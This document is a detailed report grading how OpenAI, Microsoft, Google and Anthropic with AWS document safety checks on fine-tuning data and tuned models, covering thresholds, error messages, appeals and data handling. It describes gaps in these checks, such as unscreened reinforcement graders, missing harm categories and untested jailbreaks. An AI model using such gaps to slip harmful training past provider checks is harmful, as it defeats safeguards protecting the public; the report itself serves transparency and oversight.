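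OpenAI's description doesn't include the number of test prompts. Publishing it would help customers judge how much a result depends on chance, and would give little help to anyone trying to evade the check. Suppose OpenAI blocked models that failed more than 5% of the prompts in any category, and a customer's model had a true failure rate of 2% in all 13 categories. With 20 prompts per category, two failures in the same category would block the model. The chance of this is about 6% in each category and, if the categories are independent, about 55% in at least one of them. With 500 prompts per category, the chance of a block would be close to zero.

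OpenAI also doesn't explain where the prompts come from. It might use the same set for every customer or adapt the set to each training file, and a specialised model could perform very differently on the two. A classifier, a language model or an employee might grade the answers. These details would affect what a customer should do about a failure in, say, the violence category. If the grader penalises any depiction of injury, a hospital's model might fail while answering correctly, and adding refusals to its training data could make the model less useful.

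The hospital could appeal through the general process, but OpenAI doesn't say whether an employee would look at the failed answers or whether a successful appeal would release the model. Without a false-positive rate, the hospital also can't estimate whether an appeal is more promising than paying for another round of training.

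## What Microsoft's documentation says

Microsoft covers both checks on one page, *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*. A customer who reads it will know before uploading a file that harmful text can stop the job, which OpenAI's supervised guide doesn't mention. But the page is short and gives no thresholds, and Microsoft's more detailed documents on safety testing mostly cover other tools.

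### The data check

A fine-tuning job fails if the data check finds violence, sexual content, hate or self-harm "above the specified severity level", but Microsoft doesn't state that level on the page.

Taken literally, the rule means that one passage above the level fails the whole file, but Microsoft doesn't confirm this. It also doesn't say whether the service scores each message separately or each example as a whole, which would matter to a charity whose examples pair messages about self-harm with careful, helpful replies.

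Microsoft's documentation includes a sample of the error message. It begins "The provided training data failed RAI checks for harm types" (RAI stands for responsible AI), then lists the types (hate, self-harm and violence) and includes a request to fix the data and try again. The message doesn't identify the examples that failed, so a customer with a file of 5,000 examples would know what kinds of content to look for but not where.

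Microsoft is slightly unclear about when the check runs. It describes the check as part of the "data import job" but also says that the training job is what fails. The upload checks in the general guide, *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, don't concern content, so a customer whose upload succeeds can't assume that the content has passed.

The payment rule is clearer. Microsoft says it won't charge for a job that fails because of harmful training data, which a customer can check on the invoice.

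Images have their own rules, which closely resemble OpenAI's. In its announcement of vision fine-tuning, Microsoft says that it scans images before training and excludes those containing people, faces or CAPTCHAs. Microsoft's *Troubleshooting for Azure OpenAI fine-tuning* lists the same three reasons for exclusion, with instructions to remove the images, but has no entry for harmful text. Neither document states how many images the service can skip before the job fails, although an error message that Hassan K (2025) posted on Microsoft's support forum gives a limit of 200 examples.

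### The model check

For the model check, Microsoft scores a simulated conversation using "Azure's built-in risk and safety metrics", the same approach it uses to test base models. It blocks deployment if harmful content appears "at above an acceptable rate". In a sample message that begins "This model is unable to be deployed", Microsoft identifies violence and self-harm as the problem and tells the customer to review the training data and resubmit the job. Microsoft doesn't charge for the training run in this case either.

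The advice to review the data may not help if harmless data or an unlucky random seed weakened the model's refusals, as happened in tests by Cao and colleagues. Microsoft's service picks a new seed for each job unless the customer sets one, so the same file could fail one time and pass the next.

The four categories also leave out several kinds of harm. Microsoft opens the page by warning that fine-tuned models can raise problems of manipulation, human-like behavior and privacy, but it doesn't list tests for any of these, or for advice on committing fraud. OpenAI's model check has a category for illicit acts. Judging by the published lists, a version of GPT-4o that explained how to evade taxes could therefore fail OpenAI's check and pass Microsoft's.

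In its transparency note on Azure OpenAI, a document about the service's uses and risks, Microsoft warns that a poorly fine-tuned model may repeat its training data word for word. Microsoft makes customers responsible for removing personal information from that data before fine-tuning.

### Looking for the severity level and the rate

In the transparency note's section on the risks of fine-tuning, Microsoft repeats that the evaluation filters have "predefined thresholds" that customers cannot modify, but doesn't give their values. Microsoft also doesn't give a severity level in its announcement of GPT-4 fine-tuning, which describes the data check in almost the same words as the safety page.

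Microsoft says its run-time filter's default severity threshold is "Medium" in all four categories, for both prompts and answers. It describes the fine-tuning checks as "grounded in" its content filtering, among other things, but that phrase doesn't establish that the data check uses the same threshold. Customers can configure the filter's threshold but not the data check's.

Even if the level were Medium, medium-severity text might pass, because the data check rejects content "above" its level, which could mean only high-severity text.

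None of these documents gives an acceptable rate for the model check. Microsoft also doesn't say whether either limit differs between categories, which it could do without publishing the numbers.

### What a related tool suggests about the method

Microsoft offers customers a separate tool, called risk and safety evaluations, for testing their own finished applications. Its name resembles the "risk and safety metrics" in the model check, and both involve simulated conversations, so the two probably share some components, though Microsoft doesn't say which. The description below reconstructs the model check from documents about the other tool.

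In its transparency note on the tool, Microsoft defines the same four categories, and the definitions are broad:

| Category | What the tool's definition includes |
|---|---|
| Hateful and unfair content | Hate toward people, or unfair representation of them, based on traits such as race, religion, disability status or body size |
| Sexual content | Anatomical organs, romantic relationships, pregnancy, sexual acts and sexual abuse |
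| Violent content | Physical actions meant to hurt or kill, and descriptions of weapons, including their manufacturers |
| Self-harm-related content | Actions meant to injure or kill oneself |

Under these definitions, a maternity ward's leaflets contain sexual content, and a museum's catalogue of antique rifles contains violent content. Neither is harmful, so the severity score has to distinguish them from harmful material. The tool scores severity from 0 to 7 and reports it under four labels, from "Very low" to "High". A customer can't tell from the category definitions alone whether the leaflets would pass.

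The note also defines a "defect rate", which is the percentage of test cases whose severity exceeds a threshold. This seems to be the kind of rate that the model check uses. Let *N* be the number of answers tested in a category, *y*ᵢ the severity of answer *i*, *s* the severity threshold and *r* the acceptable rate. The rule would then be to block the model if

(number of answers with *y*ᵢ > *s*) / *N* > *r*

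The safety page doesn't give *N*, *s* or *r*, and the result can depend on any of them. Suppose Microsoft tested 200 answers for violence, and 188 scored 2 or lower, eight scored 3 and four scored 5. Twelve answers would fail if *s* were 2, a defect rate of 6%, but only four would fail if *s* were 4, a rate of 2%. If *r* were 5%, Microsoft would block the model in the first case and release it in the second.

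Microsoft doesn't disclose whether its model check includes jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its rules. A tuned model might refuse an ordinary hostile request but comply with a jailbreak. The related tool can send a model ordinary hostile requests, and a Microsoft tutorial shows that it can also simulate jailbreaks.

### How accurate the related tool is

To compare the tool's labels with people's, Microsoft had both human labelers and the automated annotator score 500 short English texts from 0 to 7 for each type of risk. It then counted how often the two scores matched exactly, within one level, and within two levels. Agreement was high for sexual content and self-harm at every tolerance, and lower for violence and for hate and unfairness. Microsoft attributes the lower agreement partly to differences between the human labelers' guidelines and the annotator's.

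It gives no percentages, which makes "high" and "lower" hard to interpret. A tolerance of two levels is generous on an eight-level scale. Two annotators choosing levels uniformly at random would land within two levels of each other about 53% of the time.

Each text in this comparison had a single turn, but the model check simulates a conversation. Microsoft cautions that the findings may not extend to longer exchanges or to languages other than English, so a company that fine-tunes a model to answer customers in Finnish would have little basis for estimating how well a similar check would work.

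The tool's definition of hate includes religion and sexual orientation, but its tests cover only some groups defined by gender, race, ancestry, ethnicity or nationality. If the model check has the same gap, it could miss a model that had become hostile toward a religious group. Microsoft describes its measures of the other three harms as less developed.

Microsoft acknowledges that the tool makes mistakes in both directions and can, for example, label severely violent content "very low". It therefore tells customers that a person should review the results before deciding whether to deploy an application. The model check makes that decision automatically, so if it relies on the same metrics, Microsoft is automating a judgement that it advises customers to leave to people.

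The tool may also have changed since Microsoft wrote the note. The note describes a GPT-4o model that labels the answers, while a June 2026 page on the evaluators says they run on Microsoft's "hosted safety models". Both descriptions could refer to the same thing. Without version numbers, a customer can't tell whether the tool has changed, or whether the model check changed with it.

### Data handling

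Microsoft gives more detail about how it protects the data during the evaluations. According to the safety page, Microsoft runs them in private workspaces dedicated to each customer, in the same geography as the customer's Azure OpenAI resource. It doesn't store training data in connection with the evaluations, and it keeps only the final verdict on the model, "deployable or not deployable".

The storage promise covers the evaluations but not the uploaded file. According to Microsoft's general guide, customers can delete their training and validation files separately when they no longer need them.

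Keeping only the verdict helps protect confidentiality but makes mistakes harder to investigate. If a hospital believed Microsoft had wrongly blocked its model, there would be no record of the answers that led to the block. Microsoft would have to run the test again, and the simulated conversation might go differently.

The promise about geography is also harder to interpret for some types of training. Under the "Standard" option, training happens in the region of the customer's resource. Under the cheaper "Global" option, Microsoft copies the data and the model's weights to whichever region does the training, and under the "Developer" option, it doesn't guarantee where data stays. A company with a resource in Sweden could therefore have its model trained on another continent. The safety page still seems to require evaluation in the resource's own geography, but Microsoft doesn't explain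 how this works when training happens elsewhere.

According to the transparency note, training data "is not available to Microsoft or any third-party customers". This presumably means that Microsoft's employees don't have access to the data, not that its systems never process it. The systems have to read a file to screen it, and Microsoft lists training data among the data that the service processes. Microsoft doesn't say whether there is an exception when the data check finds something illegal.

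### Which models and methods the checks cover

The November 2025 English version of the safety page lists only GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4, which it describes as the most advanced models that customers can fine-tune. By May 2026, Microsoft's general guide listed eleven models, and GPT-4 was no longer among them.

| Models | Training methods | Named on the safety page? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Supervised, preference | Yes |
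| GPT-4o-mini | Supervised | Yes |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano | Supervised, preference | No |
| o4-mini, GPT-5 | Reinforcement | No |
| Ministral-3B, Qwen-32B, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b | Supervised | No |

New customers may be unable to train any of the models that the safety page names. In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, davevoutila (2026), a Microsoft employee, extended the training period for these two models for current customers.

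The checks very probably cover OpenAI's newer models too. Microsoft's transparency note says the evaluations apply to "advanced fine-tuned models", in a section on risks common to all Azure OpenAI models that support fine-tuning. Its glossary defines fine-tuning to include supervised, preference and reinforcement methods. But the note isn't a reliable guide to coverage. It says fine-tuning isn't available for vision models, while the general guide lists GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as accepting images and includes a sample training record with a picture.

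Among the methods for fine-tuning OpenAI's models, reinforcement fine-tuning is the one for which Microsoft's moderation is least certain. Microsoft's guide to the method doesn't mention checking either the data or the model for harmful content. The "automatic evaluations" it describes measure performance on the customer's own validation data. The model writes its own answers during training, so a data check could screen the prompts and any reference answers, but not the answers that the grader will reward. Like OpenAI, Microsoft doesn't say whether it screens the grader.

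There is some indirect evidence that the model check applies to reinforcement fine-tuning. The service pauses a reinforcement job when its cost reaches $5,000, and the customer can then deploy the latest checkpoint. According to the general guide, a paused job produces a deployable checkpoint only after safety evaluations. But that guide mainly covers supervised fine-tuning, so this rule may not apply to reinforcement jobs.

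Microsoft's documents give customers no reason to assume that either check applies to the four open-weight models. The rule about paused jobs covers only OpenAI models, because jobs for the others can't be paused. In its note on the evaluation tool, Microsoft says that it has not evaluated models it doesn't sell directly, and it tells customers to run their own safety tests on any model they use.

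When a job finishes, the customer can deploy any of the three most recent ordinary checkpoints, which are saved versions of the model. The safety page refers only to "the resulting model", so it also isn't clear whether Microsoft tests the other two.

### Grades

| Item | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Models and training methods | Described | The safety page names three models; the transparency note implies wider coverage |
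| Stage | Specified | A data check before training, a model check before deployment and a filter during use; only ordinary checkpoints are unclear |
| Harm categories | Described | The same four for both checks, with broad definitions in a related document |
| Unit judged | Described | Microsoft judges the finished model by its rate of harmful answers and scans images individually; the unit for text is unclear |
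| Detection method | Described | A simulated conversation scored with Azure's safety metrics; little about how the data check works |
| Threshold per example | Described | A fixed severity level that customers can't change |
| Failures tolerated | Described | A fixed rate for the model check; no explicit rule for the data check |
| What the customer is told | Specified | Sample messages for both checks |
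| Appeal or exemption | Not stated | Customers can only change the data and resubmit |
| Data retention and human review | Described | Clear statements about the evaluations, but no account of exceptions for flagged files |
| Error rates | Not stated | No figures for either check |
| Notice of changes | Mentioned | Dated posts announce new features; the safety page has no list of changes |

The grade for notice of changes is based on posts such as the one dated May 30, 2026 in Microsoft's *Showing tag results for reinforcement fine-tuning*, which announced that GPT-5 training had moved to general availability for invited customers. A customer could learn from such posts which models are available, but not whether a threshold has changed.

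The sample messages get the top grade because a customer can compare them with a real one. The message Ayala received was more detailed than the sample, so the documentation may understate how much customers learn from a rejection.

Microsoft's statement that customers can't modify the thresholds leaves open whether Microsoft itself would make an exception. Ayala asked about an exception on the support forum, and Microsoft doesn't say on its safety page whom to ask for one.

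## What Google's documentation says

Google offers supervised, preference and reinforcement fine-tuning, which it calls "tuning", for its Gemini models. Its documentation covers file formats, settings and prices in detail but doesn't describe any safety check on the training data or the tuned model. It does describe an optional evaluation after training and content filters, either of which a reader could mistake for a safety check on the tuned model.

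Google Cloud's tuning overview is the broadest page. As of November 24, 2026, it compared the three tuning methods and called "high-quality, well-labeled data" crucial, but didn't mention harmful data or tests for harmful answers. Google's pages on data preparation, each method, the programming interface and error codes don't describe such checks either.

Google may still run checks that its documentation doesn't mention. OpenAI's supervised fine-tuning guide also omits the data check, yet OpenAI has rejected customers' files as unsafe.

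### What Google says about training files

Google Cloud's *Prepare supervised fine-tuning data for Gemini models*, as of January 24, 2026, covers the format of each record and recommends starting with 100 examples. It also advises that the examples "should match your expected production traffic". Traffic for a model that moderates a forum includes threats and insults, and Google doesn't say whether it would accept them in a training file.

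As of August 24, 2026, Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* limits each file to 1 GB and each example to 131,072 tokens (word fragments). Like OpenAI's guide, the page has no rules about what the "dispreferred" response in each example may contain.

As of October 28, 2026, Google's interface reference listed fields for the number of examples dropped from a supervised dataset, the positions of some of them, and a reason for each. The reasons it lists are "too many tokens, contains an invalid image, contains too many images, etc." All three are technical, although "etc." leaves the list open. If Google did drop examples for harmful content, the customer could use these fields to identify them, whereas Microsoft's sample message doesn't show which examples were harmful.

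Google Cloud's *API errors*, as of September 4, 2026, explains nine error codes but doesn't mention unsafe training data or a failed safety test. Most of the codes are for problems such as missing permissions and overloaded servers. The closest match is code 400, for requests that fail validation, and its example is a request that is too long.

The service can produce more specific messages than those on this list. In the forum thread *Tune Gemini 2.5 models by using supervised fine-tuning not working*, a customer quotes an error that begins "Dataset example 1 of 20" and includes the type of content the model couldn't accept, a function call. So Google can identify which example is faulty, at least when the problem is its format.

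Other failures are much harder to interpret. Google Cloud's troubleshooting page, as of June 9, 2026, covers tuning attempts that end in "Internal error encountered". The remedy is to create an empty dataset, wait five minutes and try again, which suggests a setup fault rather than objectionable data. In another thread, *Vertex AI Gemini 2.5 Flash Fine-Tuning Issue*, a customer reports paying $579.33 for a tuned model and finding the button for sending it messages greyed out. An earlier model, trained on a smaller dataset with the same settings, had worked. According to the customer, Google's support staff found no policy restrictions and no root cause. This may have been an ordinary bug, but the customer could not have ruled out a safety block by reading the documentation.

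### From finished job to usable model

Unlike Microsoft, Google does not describe a safety test between training and deployment. As of July 29, 2026, Google says in its supervised guide that a finished model's status changes to "Succeeded", after which the customer can click "Test" to try it.

Reinforcement tuning is newer and works on Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. After a successful job, Google deploys the model from the last checkpoint to the customer's project, according to Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* (as of August 19, 2026). Google Cloud's *Quickstart* for this method (as of June 15, 2026) describes "the end-to-end workflow" as creating a job, checking its status, retrieving the model's address and querying the model. Google doesn't list passing a safety test as a condition of success, though it could be running one before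 it marks a job as successful.

A model check would also have to cover more than one model per job. In the supervised guide's sample output, two checkpoints have separate endpoints, so a customer could query either. Google doesn't list a safety-results field for the checkpoints or the final model.

In reinforcement tuning, the customer also supplies the grader, and Google may not be able to inspect it. A customer can combine up to 16 reward functions and can run one on Cloud Run, a Google service for hosting customers' code. The tuning service sends this grader an example and the model's answer, and gets back a score from −1 to 1, with an optional note for debugging. Google describes this kind of grader as "fully controlled by users".

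### The optional evaluation

Google says explicitly that its automatic evaluation applies to tuned models. A customer can request it when creating a supervised tuning job, and Google's evaluation service tests the model after training. The feature was still in preview in July 2026, and customers could configure it in only one US region.

The customer decides what to measure. They can have another model score each answer according to their instructions, count exact matches with a reference answer, or use BLEU and ROUGE, two standard measures of how much the wording of two texts overlaps. Comparing answers with a reference can reward harmful behavior, because a model that repeats the reference word for word gets a perfect score even if the reference is a death threat.

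A customer could write a safety test, for example by asking the scoring model whether each answer helps with a crime. But a bad result has no documented effect on the model's release. The Google reference has settings for the metrics, the scoring model, how answers are generated and where results are stored, but none for a pass mark. It also records evaluation errors separately from tuning job errors.

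In its guide *About supervised fine-tuning*, as of December 5, 2025, Google Cloud says that it charges for these evaluations as batch prediction jobs. The customer therefore chooses the test, pays for it and decides what to do about the result, so the test is useful for quality control but doesn't protect against a customer who wants a harmful model.

Google expects customers to do their own safety testing. On its responsible AI page, as of June 6, 2026, Google Cloud says it is important for developers to "understand and test their models to deploy safely ...". In its safety overview, as of June 4, 2026, it recommends regular evaluations, including red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke harmful answers. It also says, both there and in the September 3 version, *Safety (Responsible AI)*, that Google has invested in "comprehensive safety evaluations" of Gemini. The June overview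 doesn't mention tuning, and customers can't assume that the results of those evaluations still hold after it, since even ordinary instruction data weakened refusals in Qi and colleagues' experiments.

### The content filters

Google is far more precise about its run-time filters. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, as of July 25, 2026, defines four categories of harm that customers can choose to block:

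| Category | Google's definition, in brief |
|---|---|
| Hate speech | Negative or harmful comments about identity or protected attributes |
| Harassment | Threats, intimidation, bullying or abuse aimed at another individual |
| Sexually explicit | References to sexual acts, or other lewd content |
| Dangerous content | Content that promotes or enables access to harmful goods, services and activities |

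Google gives each answer two scores in each category, one for how likely it is to be harmful and one for how severe the harm would be. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and Google sorts them into four levels: negligible, low, medium and high. The customer chooses whether to block answers rated low or higher, medium or higher, or only high.

Google also explains how the two scores combine. By default, the API blocks an answer if either its likelihood score or its severity score reaches the chosen level, while the settings in Google's web console use only the likelihood score. If an answer has a low likelihood of being harassment but a high severity, and blocking is set to "high", the API should block it and the console should let it through. Customers can test this, but they can't test any rules about Google's training files because Google publishes none.

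Google includes an example that casts doubt on its filter. The model's instruction is "Be as mean as possible", and the user asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe. At the strictest setting, the sample result is a block for harassment, with medium likelihood and medium severity. Google defines harassment as targeting "another individual", and the universe is not an individual. In the safety overview, Google Cloud acknowledges that the filters can block benign content and miss harmful content, but it gives no rates for either error.

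Google doesn't mention tuned models in the safety overview or in its explanation of the filter settings. The filters probably cover tuned models, because Google describes the filters as a layer independent of the model, and Google Cloud says that reinforcement tuning reuses the "existing serving infrastructure". This is an inference, and a customer would have to test a tuned model to confirm it.

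Even if the filters apply, they can't stop a model's release, because they only block individual answers once people are using the model. Customers can also turn off the four configurable categories, and Google Cloud lists "off" as the default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models. Further down the same page, the instructions for sending a request list the default as blocking from medium upward, so a customer would do better to choose a setting than rely on either statement. If a tuned model had lost some of its refusals and the configurable filters were off, only its remaining refusals and Google's fixed filters could prevent a harmful answer. The fixed filters cover a much narrower range, including child sexual abuse material and sensitive personal information.

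Google says it doesn't update the configurable filter for a model version it has already released, though it may do so for future versions. A customer whose application starts blocking more answers can therefore look for a cause elsewhere. Google makes no similar commitment for tuning, where it would also be valuable. If a tuning job starts failing, the customer can't rule out a change by Google.

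### Policies, monitoring and stored data

Google's policies restrict what customers may do with its models. A September 2025 version of Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring* cites a section of the company's cloud terms called "Generative AI Safety and Abuse" and says that Google uses automated classifiers to detect possible violations of its Acceptable Use Policy and Prohibited Use Policy. The Prohibited Use Policy forbids facilitating "non-consensual intimate imagery", according to a copy captured on July 30, 2026 by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms.

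A customer can't tell from a rule like this which training files would fail. A company training a model to refuse requests for such images could have the same difficulty as Ayala's organisation, because its file would have to contain the requests.

The published monitoring process concerns prompts. As of August 25, 2026, Google Cloud said that it stored flagged prompts for up to 90 days and that authorised employees might assess them and ask the customer for clarification. Customers can ask to opt out of this logging. They can lose access to the platform for severe or recurring abuse. The published process does not show whether Google also runs the classifiers on training files.

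In the Google forum thread *Privacy on Gemini Finetuning*, a respondent quotes the "Training Restriction" clause of the service terms, which bars Google from using customers' data to train or fine-tune models without the customer's "prior permission or instruction". The clause restricts training, so Google could scan a file for violent text without breaking it.

Customers keep the original training file in their own Cloud Storage, Google's file storage service. Google also makes a transformed copy of the dataset. Google Cloud says it stores this copy and the tuned model in the region of the tuning job. The computation may move to other US or EU regions. The guide doesn't say when Google deletes the transformed copy.

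### Grades

These grades cover Google's tuning and safety documentation. The content filter details count only under "stage" because Google doesn't connect them to training files or to the approval of tuned models. For the same reason, Microsoft's default filter threshold didn't raise its grades.

| Item | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Models and training methods | Not stated | Google lists what customers can tune, but no checks that apply |
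| Stage | Mentioned | Filters exist while Gemini is in use, but Google doesn't state that they cover tuned models |
| Harm categories | Not stated | Four for the filters; none for training data or tuned models |
| Unit judged | Not stated | Google drops individual examples, but the reasons it lists are technical |
| Detection method | Not stated | The classifiers Google describes monitor use of the service |
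| Threshold per example | Not stated | Customers set thresholds for the filters only |
| Failures tolerated | Not stated | No limit for a file or a model |
| What the customer is told | Not stated | Fields for errors and dropped examples, but no safety message |
| Appeal or exemption | Not stated | The opt-out covers the logging of prompts, not a check on tuning |
| Data retention and human review | Described | Storage regions for tuning data, and a 90-day limit for flagged prompts |
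| Error rates | Not stated | Google acknowledges mistakes by the filters but gives no figures |
| Notice of changes | Not stated | The commitment about model versions covers only the filters |

The grade for data retention is generous, since the 90-day limit and the rule on employee review both apply to prompts, not tuning data. The grade is based mainly on what Google says about where it stores tuning data. A customer deciding whether to upload confidential records would still need to ask Google how long it keeps the transformed copy and who can read it.

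## What Anthropic and Amazon say about fine-tuning Claude

Anthropic wrote the usage rules for fine-tuning Claude, and AWS ran the training in Bedrock. Anthropic claimed that its fine-tuning technique kept the risk of harmful outputs low, and AWS documented an error message showing that some kind of content check existed. Neither company explained how the check worked, and AWS has since closed the service to new jobs.

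### Which Claude models customers can fine-tune

AWS first offered fine-tuning of Claude as a service run by experts. Starting in early 2024, staff at the AWS Generative AI Innovation Center worked directly with customers' data and collaborated with Anthropic's science team, according to Elaprolu, the center's head. In July, AWS released a self-service preview for Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest Claude 3 model. The preview ran only in AWS's Oregon region, and customers had to request access through their account team or a support ticket, according to AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock (Preview)* (2024). AWS made the service generally available on November 1, 2024.

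An expert who prepared a customer's data could have noticed a worrying file. After the change to self-service, customers could start a job from a web console, so any routine screening had to be automatic.

Claude 3 Haiku entered the "Legacy" state in Oregon on March 10, 2026, and customers can't start new fine-tuning jobs on a Legacy model, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*. The model reached the end of its life there on September 10. Customers in a few other regions could still use it without fine-tuning, but AWS scheduled access in the last of these regions to end on November 27, according to its model card, *Claude 3 Haiku*.

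Other official pages remained out of date. In June 2026, an Anthropic help page, *What is Amazon Bedrock?*, still described fine-tuning as a way to customize Claude. In July, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* still listed Claude 3 Haiku, and no other Claude model, four months after new fine-tuning jobs for it had ended. The sample code in Hershey's *Finetuning Claude 3 Haiku on Bedrock* (2024), a tutorial in Anthropic's developer cookbook, now names Claude Haiku 4.5, a newer model that was not on AWS's July list. Someone who found the tutorial first could easily conclude that Haiku 4.5 was available for fine-tuning.

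In its *Glossary*, Anthropic says that its own API "does not currently offer fine-tuning" and suggests that interested customers ask their Anthropic contact. Microsoft sells access to Claude through Foundry, but its June 2026 list of Claude's capabilities there doesn't include fine-tuning. Google Cloud offers Claude as a managed service that customers send requests to. So in late 2026, no public service appears to accept new fine-tuning jobs for any Claude model, although Anthropic may still make private arrangements.

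### Anthropic's safety claim

In its July 2024 announcement, Anthropic said that its fine-tuning technique "preserves the Claude 3 model family's low risk of harmful outputs". This is a stronger promise than any OpenAI, Microsoft or Google makes in its fine-tuning guides, which either describe tests that can block a bad model or mention no tests. Anthropic's statement is about the training itself, and implies that a customer's fine-tuned model will be about as safe as the original.

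Anthropic gives no evidence for this in the announcement. It doesn't describe the technique, report a test or define "low risk". The technique could involve mixing safety examples into the customer's data, limiting how far the weights can move, or screening the file first. These would fail in different circumstances. Screening, for example, would do little about the harmless-looking instruction data that weakened refusals in experiments Qi and colleagues had published the year before.

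The missing evidence would not have been hard to present. Anthropic could have given Claude 3 Haiku the same harmful requests before and after fine-tuning on several datasets, and published how often the model complied. Even one pair of numbers would have shown how much change Anthropic was willing to call "preserving" the original level of risk. Customers could also have repeated the comparison on their own models.

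Anthropic reported that, in its own demonstration, fine-tuning raised the classification accuracy of a forum moderation model from 81.5% to 99.6% and reduced tokens per query by 85%. The announcement also includes a customer's result. SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company, reported a 73% increase in positive feedback on its agents' responses.

Anthropic published accuracy results for a model before and after fine-tuning, but no equivalent safety results. It may have run safety tests and kept them private, so readers can't tell whether its safety claim is based on tests or on confidence in the method.

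Anthropic published another post when the service became generally available. According to a short summary by Plushcap, a website that catalogues company blogs, the post covers tests on classification, structured outputs, brand voice and customer support. These tests all measure performance, though a summary this short could have left out a safety result.

### The "automated tests" error

The only clear sign of a content check is in AWS's *Troubleshooting model customization issues*, which lists errors with advice on each. In one error message, AWS tells the customer that automated tests "flagged this fine-tuning job" for including materials "potentially inconsistent with Anthropic's third-party license terms". AWS advises customers who get this message to make sure their training dataset contains nothing inconsistent with Anthropic's usage policies, and to contact support if the error persists.

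A customer can learn from this that AWS's service ran automated tests on Claude fine-tuning jobs, with Anthropic's rules as the standard, and that the remedies were to change the data or ask for help. A flag probably stopped the job, because AWS directs customers with failed jobs to this list of errors.

The tests probably examined the training data, because AWS's heading for the error nearly matches "Fine-Tuning Materials", the term in Anthropic's contract for the data a customer provides. But AWS doesn't say when the tests ran. It could instead have tested the finished model and attributed a bad result to the data, as Microsoft does when it tells customers with a blocked model to review their training data.

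Anthropic's licence terms cover more than its usage policy, which makes the standard less clear. AWS publishes Claude's "end user license agreement" in *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*. The version of August 18, 2025 requires customers to follow the usage policy and forbids them to use Claude to train competing AI models. A harmless training file could therefore raise a licensing problem. AWS's sample message could apply to that file or to one full of death threats, so the customer would have to work out which problem to fix.

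On the same page, AWS describes other errors much more precisely. The sample message for an overlong example gives its length and the limit: "Maximum input token count 4097 exceeds limit of 4096". Another quotes the start of the record that exceeded a character limit. For flagged content, AWS gives no score, threshold, category or record, so a customer with 10,000 examples would know only that something in the job might conflict with a long contract.

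The advice about usage policies also creates a problem for anyone who wants to repeat Anthropic's forum demonstration, because AWS doesn't say whether a threat labelled as a threat counts as "inconsistent" with the policy. Presumably Anthropic's own file passed, or Anthropic trained the model in some other way. The announcement doesn't say which, and it doesn't warn customers with similar projects that the tests exist.

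### What customers could learn before uploading

The launch material didn't warn customers about this error. In its November 2024 launch post, *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku model in Amazon Bedrock*, AWS goes through the whole process of choosing the model, pointing to the training file, setting the training options, buying capacity and trying out the result, but doesn't describe a safety test at any step.

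The post gives precise rules for the training file. It can have from 32 to 10,000 lines and be up to 10 GB in size, and each entry must have fewer than 32,000 tokens. The only rule about wording is to avoid two labels that mark whose turn it is in a conversation. Customers can easily search a file for those labels, but AWS offers no comparable rule for harmful text.

AWS also suggests using larger Claude models to write training examples. This makes the reference to licence terms more confusing, since Anthropic generally forbids using Claude to train competing models. Anthropic's terms make an exception for its fine-tuning services, provided the training is solely for the customer's use of those services. A customer who followed AWS's suggestion should therefore have been safe, but would have needed to read two contracts to be sure.

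Hershey's tutorial covers the same material for programmers. Its rules concern the order of messages, such as starting with the user and ending with the assistant. It includes code for checking a job's status but doesn't explain what to do if the tests flag the job. The AWS support article *How do I resolve errors when I fine-tune models on Amazon Bedrock?* covers permissions, regions, file formats and image sizes but not the content tests.

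### Anthropic's terms and its access to data

Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, as of November 2026, have a short clause on fine-tuning. It defines the services, the customer's data and the resulting model, and states that the services use the data for "generating or validating" fine-tuned models. "Validating" probably means measuring the model's performance on a second set of examples, which AWS's launch post describes as an optional part of a fine-tuning job. The clause doesn't mention screening the data or testing the model for harmful behavior.

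The automated tests probably ran on AWS's own systems. In the terms, Anthropic says that the technology it provides for Bedrock "does not give Anthropic access to any Customer instance", including the inputs and outputs. AWS says that model providers can't enter the accounts where their models run. Anthropic could still have designed the tests, chosen the threshold or received a report of each flag, but neither company says whether Anthropic did.

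A flag could have had consequences beyond one failed job. Under the Bedrock agreement, Anthropic can suspend a customer it reasonably believes is breaking the usage policy, and customers must cooperate with its reasonable requests for information about how they use Claude. Anthropic could enforce its rules this way without looking inside a customer's account. A customer who triggered the error by accident could not tell whether Anthropic would hear about it.

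Anthropic's statement on access has an exception for what it calls "Covered Models". For these, Anthropic may keep and review inputs, outputs and other usage data for safety, even if the customer uses the model through a cloud platform. Training files seem to fall within this exception because the service terms classify fine-tuning data as "Customer Content". The Bedrock agreement defines that term as inputs and outputs, so a file a customer submits is an input.

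The exception probably never affected Claude 3 Haiku. Anthropic doesn't name the Covered Models in the terms, but its recent concern has been with models far more capable than Haiku. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a system for detecting misuse of models such as Claude Fable 5.1 while the data stays in cloud storage the customer controls. Anthropic plans to support it on Bedrock. If Anthropic opens these newer models to fine-tuning, customers would need to check whether the model is a Covered Model and where the safety review takes place before relying on Anthropic's 2024 assurance that training data remains within their AWS environment.

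### Two companies, one check

Because Anthropic makes the model and AWS hosts it, each company had a reason to say little. Anthropic states in its terms that it is not responsible for the platforms through which customers buy Claude, and AWS refers customers to Anthropic's policies for the meaning of a flag. Suppose a charity wanted to know before uploading whether its examples of online abuse would pass. It could learn from Anthropic's policy which uses were acceptable, and from AWS's page that an automated test existed. It could not learn from either what the test looked for in the file.

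A mistaken flag would have raised the same difficulty. The customer's first contact was AWS support, and AWS doesn't say whether support staff could overrule a test based on another company's rules. Staff might also have needed to read the file, although AWS says in a support answer that no human has access to Bedrock customers' inputs. The Bedrock agreement has a general process for disputes with Anthropic, but it is slow for a customer with a blocked training job, because it allows 45 days to settle informally before either side can go to arbitration.

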